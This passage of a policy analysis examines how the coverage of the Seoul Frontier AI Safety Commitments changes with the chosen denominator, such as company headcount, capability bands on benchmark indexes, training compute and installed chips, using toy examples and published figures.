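# Choosing a denominator for measuring how much AI is covered by voluntary safety commitments

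## What the Seoul commitments cover and how a coverage ratio is built

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises that companies make about how they will develop and release AI. No law requires these promises, and they include no penalties for breaking them. The most prominent set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed up that day, and four more had joined by February 2025.

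The share of the world's AI that the Seoul commitments cover is a fraction: the signatories' AI divided by all AI. AI has no natural unit, so one can measure it by the number of companies that build it, the capability of their best models, the computing used in training, the number of people who use the products, the volume of data the models process, or the harm that the uses could do. Each measure gives a different denominator and a different coverage ratio for the same twenty signatories. The differences can be large enough that the commitments cover nearly all AI by one measure and less than half by another.

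### What the companies promised

The copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings. Under these, companies commit to manage severe risks, to be accountable for doing so, and to be reasonably open with outsiders about it.

The first four paragraphs contain most of the important commitments. A signatory agrees to assess the risks of its models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It agrees to set thresholds, which are the levels of severe risk it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and to explain how it chose them. It also agrees to describe the safeguards that will keep a model under those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. Finally, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at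 all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

The other four paragraphs are softer. Companies promise to keep investing in this work, assign people and resources to it, tell the public how they are carrying it out (except for details that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information), and explain what part outsiders play in checking it. The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document setting out their thresholds and procedures, by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

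Governments and other "trusted actors" may have input, but each company sets its own thresholds, so two signatories can make the same promise with quite different levels of danger in mind. The commitments also let a company change its approach later if it says so publicly and gives reasons.

According to the list in TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, nine of the first sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates. The other three are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) from China.

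The four later signatories are Magic, MiniMax, 01.AI and Nvidia. The UK government added them to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, and the page recorded no later changes as of June 2026. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, described the four companies the day they were added. Magic is a Californian company that wants to reach artificial general intelligence by automating research and coding. MiniMax builds multimodal models and character chatbots in China, 01.AI is a Chinese specialist in open-source language models, and Nvidia mainly designs the chips that other AI developers use for training. They joined three days before the Paris summit opened, so they had almost no time before the deadline for their safety frameworks.

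Several large developers did not sign the Seoul commitments. The best known are Chinese: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; DeepSeek; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Tencent; and Xiaomi. MLex names Alibaba and Tencent as backers of two signatories, MiniMax and Zhipu, and Xiaomi as a backer of Zhipu. Investing in a signatory doesn't bind the investor, so Alibaba's own models are still not covered. Some of these companies have made other commitments, however. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek all signed a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024.

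### The clause that limits them to frontier models

At the end of the Seoul commitments, the signatories limit all references to models and systems to "frontier AI models or systems only". They define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of work and must also "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

That takes a great deal of AI out. The ranking system that decides which posts a Facebook user sees comes from a signatory and reaches an enormous number of people, but it isn't general-purpose, so Meta has promised nothing about it in Seoul. A small language model that runs on a phone may be general-purpose, but it comes nowhere near the most advanced models. The same goes for a specialised model that designs proteins, however dangerous its designs might be. (A company can go further than the text if it likes. G42 has written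 in its own framework that it needs measures for biological design tools.)

It is harder to say how close to the best models a model must be for the clause to cover it, because the text gives no test for "match", no list of models, and no date for the comparison. On a strict reading, only the very best models in the world at any moment are frontier AI. A signatory's model from last year would then drop out of scope as soon as rivals released better ones, even if millions of people still used it. A sufficiently capable release from DeepSeek, which has signed nothing, could push every signatory's models out at once. Presumably nobody in Seoul meant that. A looser reading, in which "the most advanced models" are a group near the top, makes more sense of the document, but someone then has to decide how wide the group is.

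A similar problem arose with the earlier White House commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the July 2023 wording applied to models more powerful than the industry frontier at the time, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. By September, it applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. The September wording would therefore cover the next model from any company that builds them, whereas the Seoul wording may not cover any models from a signatory that trails the leaders.

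The numerator of a coverage ratio can be all the AI that signatories make or only the AI that falls within the commitments. Suppose there are only two companies in the world. One has signed, and its systems handle 100 units of use: 30 on its frontier model, 50 on small models and 20 on a recommender system. The other has not signed and also handles 100 units, 20 of them on a frontier model. The signatory's systems account for half of all use, but the commitments apply to only 30 of the 200 units, or 15%. If only frontier use is counted, they apply to 30 of 50 units, or 60%.

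All three percentages are correct, and each could be described as the "share of AI covered by the Seoul commitments". The 50% figure is the easiest to produce because it needs only company totals. The other two need figures for each model and a decision about which models are frontier.

### The formula and a toy case

The general formula for a coverage ratio C is a weighted average of signatures:

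C = sum(w_i × s_i) / sum(w_i)

Here i indexes the developers in the denominator. The weight w_i is the amount of AI that developer i accounts for, in the chosen unit, and s_i is 1 if developer i signed and 0 if not. The ratio is the signatories' total weight divided by the total weight of all the developers.

Two of the possible units are training compute and inference tokens. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A token is a small piece of text, image or video data, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads or produces. Inference tokens are the ones a model handles when somebody uses it, rather than during training.

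Now take three developers. A and B have signed and C has not. (The numbers are again invented.)

| Unit of weight | A (signed) | B (signed) | C (not signed) | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 67% |
| Training compute, share of total | 60 | 30 | 10 | 90% |
| Users, millions | 500 | 100 | 400 | 60% |
| Inference tokens, share of total | 20 | 10 | 70 | 30% |

The users row, for instance, is (500 × 1 + 100 × 1 + 400 × 0) / 1,000, or 60%. The signatures are the same in every row, but the ratios differ because C uses little compute for training and its models are used very heavily, while A uses most of the world's training compute and accounts for only a fifth of the tokens. A supporter of the commitments could quote the second row and a critic could quote the fourth, and both figures would be correct.

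A new signatory raises coverage by its own share of the total. If C signs, coverage rises to 100% in every row, a gain of 33 points by headcount, 10 by training compute, 40 by users and 70 by tokens. A diplomat with time to court one more company would therefore rank the candidates differently depending on the denominator.

Incomplete data also tends to overstate coverage. The denominator should include every developer, but the developers nobody has heard of are mostly non-signatories, because the signatories are on a public list. If a fourth developer outside the commitments handles another 25 units of tokens that nobody has counted, true coverage in the last row is 30 out of 125, or 24%, rather than 30%.

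The value of s_i does not have to be 0 or 1. It could instead be a score for the quality of each signatory's safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the frameworks of twelve companies and finds that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the current median. Replacing each 1 with such a score would sharply lower every coverage ratio. From here on, this report uses nominal coverage, which gives every signatory full credit regardless of the quality of its framework. Nominal coverage measures how much AI the commitments reach, so it is an upper limit on how much AI they make safer. If the ratio also included quality, a reader could not tell whether a low figure came from missing companies or weak frameworks.

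The formula assigns signatures to developers, so its numerator counts all the AI that signatories make. Following the scope clause requires changing the weights to exclude models below the frontier from both the numerator and the denominator.

### Whose AI is it?

Filling in the weights requires an attribution rule, which determines whose AI a given use counts as. The obvious candidates are the developer that trained the model, the company that hosts it on its own servers, and the company whose product it runs in. All three are the same company when someone chats with a company's own model in its own app on its own servers, but a lot of AI use involves more than one company.

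Suppose a bank's customer-service app uses an OpenAI model that runs on Microsoft's cloud. Under the developer rule, this use counts as OpenAI's, and under the hosting rule, it counts as Microsoft's. Both companies have signed the commitments, so the coverage ratio is the same under either rule. Under the product rule, the use counts as the bank's, and because the bank hasn't signed, it drops out of the numerator. Adding up company reports can also count the same tokens twice if OpenAI and Microsoft both include them in their totals.

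The other hard case is DeepSeek, which publishes the trained parameters of its models (open weights) so that anyone can run them. Suppose a signatory offers one of these models to its cloud customers. The developer rule counts that use as DeepSeek's, and so as uncovered, while the hosting rule counts it as covered. In the toy case, if half of C's 70 units of tokens ran on B's servers, token coverage would be 30% by developer and 65% by host, a larger difference than any plausible error in the data would make.

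The Seoul text doesn't quite settle whether the commitments cover a model that a signatory hosts but did not train. The companies commit to developing and deploying "their frontier AI models and systems" responsibly. A cloud company that adds DeepSeek's model to its catalogue is arguably deploying a system, and perhaps that system is in some sense its own. But most of the commitments only make sense for whoever trains the model. A host cannot assess risks before and during a training run that happened at another company, or halt the development of a model that already exists. About the only part of the Seoul text it can carry out is declining to offer the model.

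From here on, we attribute each model to its developer. This fits the commitments best and avoids most double counting, because a model usually has one developer but may have dozens of hosts and thousands of products.

The rule ignores what anyone other than a model's original developer does. A signatory that runs a cloud service can watch for misuse of other developers' models and cut off customers, but it gets no credit for doing so. If a signatory builds a product on a non-signatory's model and tests it carefully, the whole product still counts as uncovered. If someone strips the safeguards from a signatory's open-weight model and runs the altered copy, that use still counts as covered, even though the person running it has made no commitments.

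### Counting companies

Most people who talk about coverage don't choose a denominator and just count companies. The figures they usually repeat are "sixteen companies" and "twenty companies". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the press release for the launch, also describes the sixteen as representing "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which is a claim about coverage that gives no denominator.

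A proper headcount sets every w_i to 1. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, grades nine developers on their safety practices using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai and Mistral. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not. Headcount coverage is therefore 7/9, or 78%.

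Adding the four other absentees, ByteDance, Moonshot, Tencent and Xiaomi, which all have a fair claim to be leading developers, lowers the figure to 7/13, or 54%. Counting all twenty signatories alongside the six absentees brings it back up to 20/26, or 77%. Among only the Chinese companies in that last set, it is 3/9, or 33%. The signatories are the same throughout, and only the choice of which companies to count changes. A headcount seems to be the only denominator that needs no data beyond a list of companies, but whoever draws up the list has a good deal of control over the answer.

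Equal weighting is a worse problem, because Google and Magic each count as one company. Google develops the Gemini models and offers them to users of its search engine and phones. Magic is a start-up focused narrowly on code, and its safety policy promised that it would develop detailed evaluations of dangerous capabilities before deploying frontier coding models. Depending on how one reads the scope clause, Magic may have had no model to which the commitments applied when it signed. If Google left the list and another company like Magic joined, headcount coverage would not change.

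The same thing happened on the real list in February 2025, when four more companies raised coverage by company count from 62% to 77% of the 26 companies above. Measured by training compute or users, coverage would have risen only by those four companies' share of the total, and Nvidia, the largest of them, makes its money from chips. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about the White House commitments, in which some companies that largely do not develop models promised to protect their model weights.

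A headcount is still the right measure for some purposes. The number of companies willing to sign on to a norm is decent evidence of whether it has taken hold in an industry, and small companies count because some of them become large ones. A headcount is also easy to check, since anyone can read the list of signatories.

### Signing and publishing

Signing the commitments is also different from publishing the safety framework that signatories promised. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, tracks these frameworks. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve are signatories, so ten months after the Paris deadline, 60% of signatories had published the framework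 they had promised by that date. The March 2025 edition also counted twelve.

METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes the other eight companies. 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. METR counts neither, which seems right, particularly for Samsung, since the scope clause leaves out the sort of models that are small enough to run on a phone. A more generous count could include both and reach fourteen.

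The total may have changed slightly since then. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute still listed Z.ai and Mistral as signatories without a framework, so the total was at most eighteen. A figure close to twelve is more likely, since the total barely changed through most of 2025. Of the nine developers the institute covered, 78% had signed and 56% had both signed and published a framework.

A company can publish a framework that omits some of what it promised at Seoul. According to METR's breakdown of the twelve frameworks, nine included capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards), nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June 2026, on the Future of Life Institute's reading, four of those six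 (all but G42 and Microsoft) had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

Counting the companies that have frameworks doesn't capture changes in what those frameworks commit them to do. Anthropic published the first framework of this type in September 2023, and METR now lists nine versions of it. In the February 2026 version, as Zhang and colleagues note, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, which is close to the core of what it had agreed to in Seoul. METR's tally includes Anthropic as one company with a framework both before and after that revision, so its s_i in the formula is 1 throughout.

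## Frontier capability

A headcount of developers gives Google and Magic the same weight. One way to fix that is to count only developers whose models are at or near the top in capability. This also suits the Seoul commitments, which apply only to frontier models.

This denominator has three versions. The narrowest contains only the most capable model in the world, so coverage is either 100% or 0%, depending on whether its developer has signed. A wider version includes every developer with a model in the frontier band (within a stated distance of the best model on a capability index) and counts each developer once. The widest includes every model and weights each one by its capability score.

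### How many benchmarks become one score

All three versions need a single number for how capable a model is, and no individual test provides it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, only distinguishes models within a certain range of capability. It can't separate the best models once they score close to 100%, or weak models that score near zero.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, gets round this by combining 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the index, fits one statistical model to all the results at once. Each AI model m gets a capability C_m, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. The expected score is then a logistic curve:

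expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_b × (C_m − D_b)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope sets how quickly scores change on either side of that point. Nobody chooses the difficulties by hand. They come from overlaps in the data. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 show which model is stronger, and that helps to show how hard tests 1 and 3 are relative to each other. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score. (Google DeepMind, whose models are on the list, funded the paper that set out the method, though Epoch has full rights over the index.)

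The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it has no maximum. A 10-point gap is supposed to mean the same thing anywhere on the scale, but a single score can only be interpreted by comparing it with another model's.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses a simpler method. Version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category weighted 25%. Most evaluations measure how many tasks a model gets right. One is a rating from head-to-head comparisons, which the company converts to a number between 0 and 1 before averaging.

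The result is roughly an average of test scores, and the tests change between versions of the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 in September 2026, but its *GPT-6 Astra* page now lists a score of 57. Raschka, who records these scores in a gallery of model designs, warns that score differences between versions may come from the tests as well as from the models. A band therefore has to use one version of one index.

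### The single best model

Every record-setting model on Epoch AI's index, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. All three signed in Seoul, so coverage of the best model has been 100% since then. Coverage is currently also 100% on version 5 of the other index, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

This ratio can only be 100% or 0%, and a single release from a company that hasn't signed could plausibly switch it from one to the other. On GDPval-AA, a test of realistic work tasks, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a rating of 1866 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, a rating of 1856. The margins of error are 26 and 27 points, so the 10-point gap is too small to show which model is better. If the full index were that close, noise could determine whether the ratio was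 100% or 0%.

### Widening the band

A band is more stable, but someone has to choose its width. The table below shows how wide the band must be to include each of nine leading developers. It uses scores Epoch AI published on 29 May 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.4.

| Band below the best model | Lowest score included | Developers that enter | Signatories in the band | Coverage ratio |
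|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model only | 159.4 | OpenAI | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| 5 points | 154.4 | Google (156.6), Anthropic (156.2), Meta (155.1) | 4 of 4 | 100% |
| 10 points | 149.4 | Moonshot (151.6, not signed), Alibaba (150.2, not signed), Z.ai (149.9) | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| 15 points | 144.4 | xAI (147.4), DeepSeek (146.5, not signed) | 6 of 9 | 67% |

Coverage is 100% in the five-point band but falls to 71% in the next one. The top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the three bands correspond to roughly four, nine and thirteen months of progress. Coverage is therefore complete if "the frontier" means the best models of the past four months, but not if it includes models that would have led nine months ago.

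The figures in the last row come from older models, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek had released V4 Pro by the end of April 2026, so the company may belong in the 10-point row, which would lower coverage there to 5 out of 8, or 63%. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the model could plausibly belong in the 5-point band or fall outside the 10-point one.

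The other index, from Artificial Analysis, includes Xiaomi. In MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index*, a consultancy's copy of that ranking on 7 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 led with 61.4 points. Alibaba was 4.8 points behind, Xiaomi 7.6 and DeepSeek 9.9. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were therefore within 5 points of the top, which gives 75% coverage, whereas the same band on Epoch's index gave 100% nine days earlier. Points on the two indexes aren't equivalent, so "within five points of the frontier" means little unless the index is named.

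The band also moves when the top score changes. Three days after that ranking, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 was nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. If the other scores had not changed, the lower edge of a 5-point band rose from 56.4 to about 60. That change removed Alibaba from the band, left only Anthropic and OpenAI, and raised coverage from 75% to 100% without any new signatures.

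Moonshot has since caught up a good deal. By 17 July, its Kimi K3 was within three points of the leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so even a 5-point band on that edition included a non-signatory. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among developers, followed by SpaceXAI (the xAI of the Seoul list), Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Six of the top seven developers, or 86%, had signed, all except Moonshot. Google, which had supplied some of the record-setters, ranked below two Chinese developers, and a narrow band would have excluded Google while including Moonshot.

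### Weighting by capability

Weighting every developer by its score, which seems to avoid the need for a cut-off, gives almost the same result as counting developers. Signatories account for 925 of the 1,373 total points in the table, or 67%, and for 6 of the 9 developers. The two shares are close because the scores only range from 146 to 159, so every developer gets nearly the same weight.

The zero on Epoch's scale is arbitrary. Epoch could have subtracted 140 from every score without losing any information, since the gaps between models would stay the same, but the signatories' share would then be 75% (85 of 113 points). Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, since 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, and adding up the temperatures of several cities wouldn't show which country has the most heat.

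One could convert the scores into a unit with a true zero. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model can complete half the time. If each developer's weight doubles with every 5 points, the signatories' share of the nine developers' total is 81%. This is probably the least bad version, but the rule of thumb is old, and the total is hard to interpret because ten models that can each do a one-hour task are no substitute for one that can do a ten-hour task.

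The Artificial Analysis score does have a zero, which a model gets if it fails everything. But the sum of these scores still makes no sense as a measure of how much AI there is, and it depends on how many times each model is listed. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra five times, once for each level of reasoning effort, with scores of 57, 55, 55, 52 and 43. These give OpenAI 262 points for one release, while a developer that offered the same model only at the top setting would get 57.

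Capability is a property of each model, not a quantity that can be added up across models. It can be used to rank models or to choose which ones a denominator includes, but the weight given to each model has to come from another measure. The usable capability denominators are therefore the best model and the capability band.

### The case for looking only at the frontier

The argument for this denominator is based on the premises that the worst risks come from the most capable models and that new dangers appear in those models first. So if the companies at the frontier have signed, the commitments cover the AI that matters most, and leaving out the rest matters little.

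The first premise is plausible as a claim about what models could do. A model that can plan and carry out a long cyberattack can do more damage than one that loses track halfway through. But a model doesn't have to be at the frontier to be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an experiment from October 2026 with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The researchers used it to write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 scores as well on Epoch's cyber index as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. Z.ai has signed the Seoul commitments, but GLM-5.3 may not count as frontier AI on a strict reading of their scope clause.

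The second premise is stronger. If a danger depends on general capability, the leading model will reach the necessary level first, more or less by definition. The main exceptions are specialised systems. Epoch notes that a highly specialised model can score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field, so a dangerous biology model might never come near the frontier band. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so a new danger may first appear in a model that isn't on any public index.

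Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. The premises establish only where a danger starts, and it can later spread to other developers. To show where safety commitments are needed, the argument must also assume that dealing with a danger at the frontier takes care of it later, when less advanced developers can build the same thing.

### How long a capability stays covered

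Suppose a signatory is the first to reach a given level of capability, and the fastest developer outside the commitments reaches it L months later. During those L months, signatories make every model at that level, so coverage of the capability is 100%. That coverage then falls below 100%, and it may keep falling as more outsiders reach the same level. By then the leading signatories have built a better model, so coverage of the best model is still 100%. It would stay there indefinitely even if every dangerous capability spread to non-signatories a few months after its discovery.

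The best available stand-in for L is the lag of open-weight models behind the leading model. Epoch estimated this lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by taking that day's best open-weight model and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six months under a stricter test that required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the older leader's. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11.

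Both lags may be underestimates. Epoch points to evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks and that these models do worse on private ones. Epoch also can't score models that the leading companies haven't released.

Open-weight developers and non-signatories are also different groups. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Z.ai have all released open-weight models, and all have signed. Alibaba hasn't signed, and it offers some of its best models only through its own service. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index, but this is weak evidence about L because its developer, Z.ai, has signed. Epoch's four-month figure is more useful because, for most of the period it covers, DeepSeek and then Moonshot had the best-scoring open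 models, and neither has signed.

Comparing countries gives another estimate. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The six large developers missing from the Seoul list are all Chinese, and none can be ahead of the best Chinese developer, so by this measure their average lag should be at least seven months.

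Coverage of a fixed level of capability can fall as more developers reach it, as GPT-5 shows. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with a score of 150. Moonshot and Alibaba both passed that score on 20 April 2026, so signatories were the only developers at that level for about eight months at most. (This is longer than Epoch's average partly because Epoch starts counting later, when the leading model pulls clearly ahead of the open one.) At the end of May, six of the nine developers in the table were at or above 150, and four of those six had signed. Coverage of GPT-5-level capability had fallen from 100% to 67%, while coverage of the best model had not changed.

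If a capability remains dangerous for three years after it first appears, the commitments fully cover it for 11% of that time with a lag of four months and 22% with a lag of eight months.

Supporters of the frontier denominator can reply that the first few months matter more than the rest. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article about selling AI chips to China, argues that even a seven-month American lead is critical because it gives the government and companies time to strengthen their defences before a capability spreads. The same reasoning applies to signatories. If a signatory finds that its new model can break into hospital networks, hospitals have a chance to fix their systems before other developers catch up.

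That is a good reason to care about the frontier, and it may be enough in cybersecurity, where a fix can stop an attack permanently. But advance notice only helps if the company warns people and they act in time. The Seoul text makes exceptions for details that are risky to disclose or commercially sensitive, and these could easily cover a warning about a specific new danger. Some dangers also have no quick fix, so a few months' notice won't help much when the capability reaches a developer that has made no commitments.

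### A frontier defined by its leaders

The 100% figure is also partly circular. On a strict reading of the scope clause, the commitments apply only to the best models at the time, and the companies that make those models have signed, so coverage is complete. If the seventeen signatories other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew, coverage of the record-setting models on Epoch's index would still be 100%.

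The 100% figure isn't true purely by definition, because nothing in the text guarantees that the leader will be a signatory. If Moonshot took the top spot, the figure would fall to zero. The current 100% shows that the governments got the right companies to sign, but it can't measure any progress after that. Persuading DeepSeek or Alibaba to join at any time since 2024 would have been a considerable diplomatic success without adding anything to the ratio.

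Defenders of the Seoul text would say that the frontier should move, because the commitments exist to make companies look for dangers nobody has seen yet, and the newest and most capable models are the place to look. A fixed level would soon be out of date. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 129 on Epoch's index, and by August 2025 OpenAI had released a free open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, that scores 141. A rule that still treated every model above 129 as frontier AI would require severe-risk assessments for many ordinary models.

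This is a convincing defence of the scope clause, but not of the coverage figure. A company can reasonably concentrate its testing on its newest model, since it has already tested the old ones. But a dangerous capability is still dangerous after a better model comes out. A measure of how much dangerous AI the commitments cover therefore has to keep the cut-off where it was when the danger appeared, as in the GPT-5 example, even though the result will usually look worse every year.

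## Training compute and installed computing power

Unlike capability scores, amounts of computing power, or compute, can meaningfully be added together. Compute has a true zero, and two training runs of 10^25 operations involve exactly as much arithmetic as one run of 2 × 10^25. Lawmakers already use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. But the word refers to at least four quantities, and the Seoul signatories' share ranges from about a third to 100% depending on which one is measured.

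| Quantity | What goes into the total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a legal threshold | Models whose training took more than a set number of operations, or the developers of those models | Model development |
| Total training compute | The operations in all training runs | Model development |
| Installed chips by user | The AI chips each developer has at its disposal, owned or rented | Capacity |
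| Installed chips by owner | The AI chips each company owns, whoever uses them | Capacity |

Training compute is the total number of operations used in a training run, which is fixed once the run ends, while installed computing power is the rate at which a developer's chips can perform operations. Installed computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second with that of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. An H100 has a rated peak of 1,979 trillion of these operations per second, so a million of them at full speed would pass 10^26 operations in about 14 hours. Real training is considerably slower, but a developer with a million H100-equivalents can still do much more in a year than train one model.

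Developers use most of their chips for work other than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A chip count therefore measures a company's capacity to build and run models, whereas training compute reflects the models it has already built.

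### Training runs above a legal threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a figure that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as an emerging standard for additional scrutiny.

A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, from twelve developers. Nine of the twelve had signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The other three were ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Coverage is therefore 75% by developer but 91% by model, because each non-signatory has only one model on the list.

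Only two of the 33 models remain at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. xAI's Grok-3 used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 but labels that estimate speculative, with a plausible range that starts well below the threshold. Both companies have signed, so coverage is 100% whether or not Claude Opus 4 is included. Moving from the European threshold to the Californian one raises coverage by 25 percentage points, much as narrowing the frontier band did.

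The 75% figure could be a little too high. Epoch found another 22 models that it believed were below 10^25 but couldn't confidently rule out being above it, including the video generator Kling. Kling's developer, Kuaishou, hasn't signed, and counting it would lower coverage to 9 of 13 developers, or 69%.

A bigger concern is that the list includes no models from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, the non-signatories closest to the frontier in capability. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, whose training compute is known, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Newer models from these companies may have crossed it, but the count is a poor guide to who could build a dangerous model because it includes Aramco and leaves out DeepSeek.

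Nobody can fully update the list, because there are no published training-compute estimates for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In mid-2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Training compute for frontier language models had been growing about fivefold a year since 2020, so one would expect a larger run by then. The leading companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them, or they may have used the compute elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies spending heavily on experiments to find better training methods, and notes that Grok 4 wasn't thought markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5.

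The number of models above both thresholds will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP and 165 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Some of these models will surely come from companies outside the commitments, so coverage at 10^26 will probably fall below 100%, as coverage of GPT-5-level capability already has.

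### Total training compute

Another way to measure coverage is to weight each model above a threshold by its training compute instead of counting each model once. Epoch gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, totaling about 1.24 × 10^27 FLOP. The three models from non-signatories account for 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP of that, so coverage is 96%.

The total rests on estimates, and Grok-3 alone makes up 37% of it, but removing Grok-3 only lowers coverage to 94%. The total also leaves out every training run below 10^25 FLOP, including those from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Adding fifty such runs by non-signatories, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, would still leave coverage at 80%, and counting signatories' many smaller runs would raise it.

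By total training compute, the commitments covered nearly all known large-scale model development up to mid-2025. This is the highest figure from any compute measure that includes non-signatories in its total. Supporters of the commitments should probably quote it, although it is more than a year old.

### Chips by user

More recent data are available for installed chips. Epoch's September 2026 estimates give the computing power that five American developers had for research, training and serving users at the end of December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents. All five have signed the Seoul commitments.

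| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | Electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
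| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | Known data centres |

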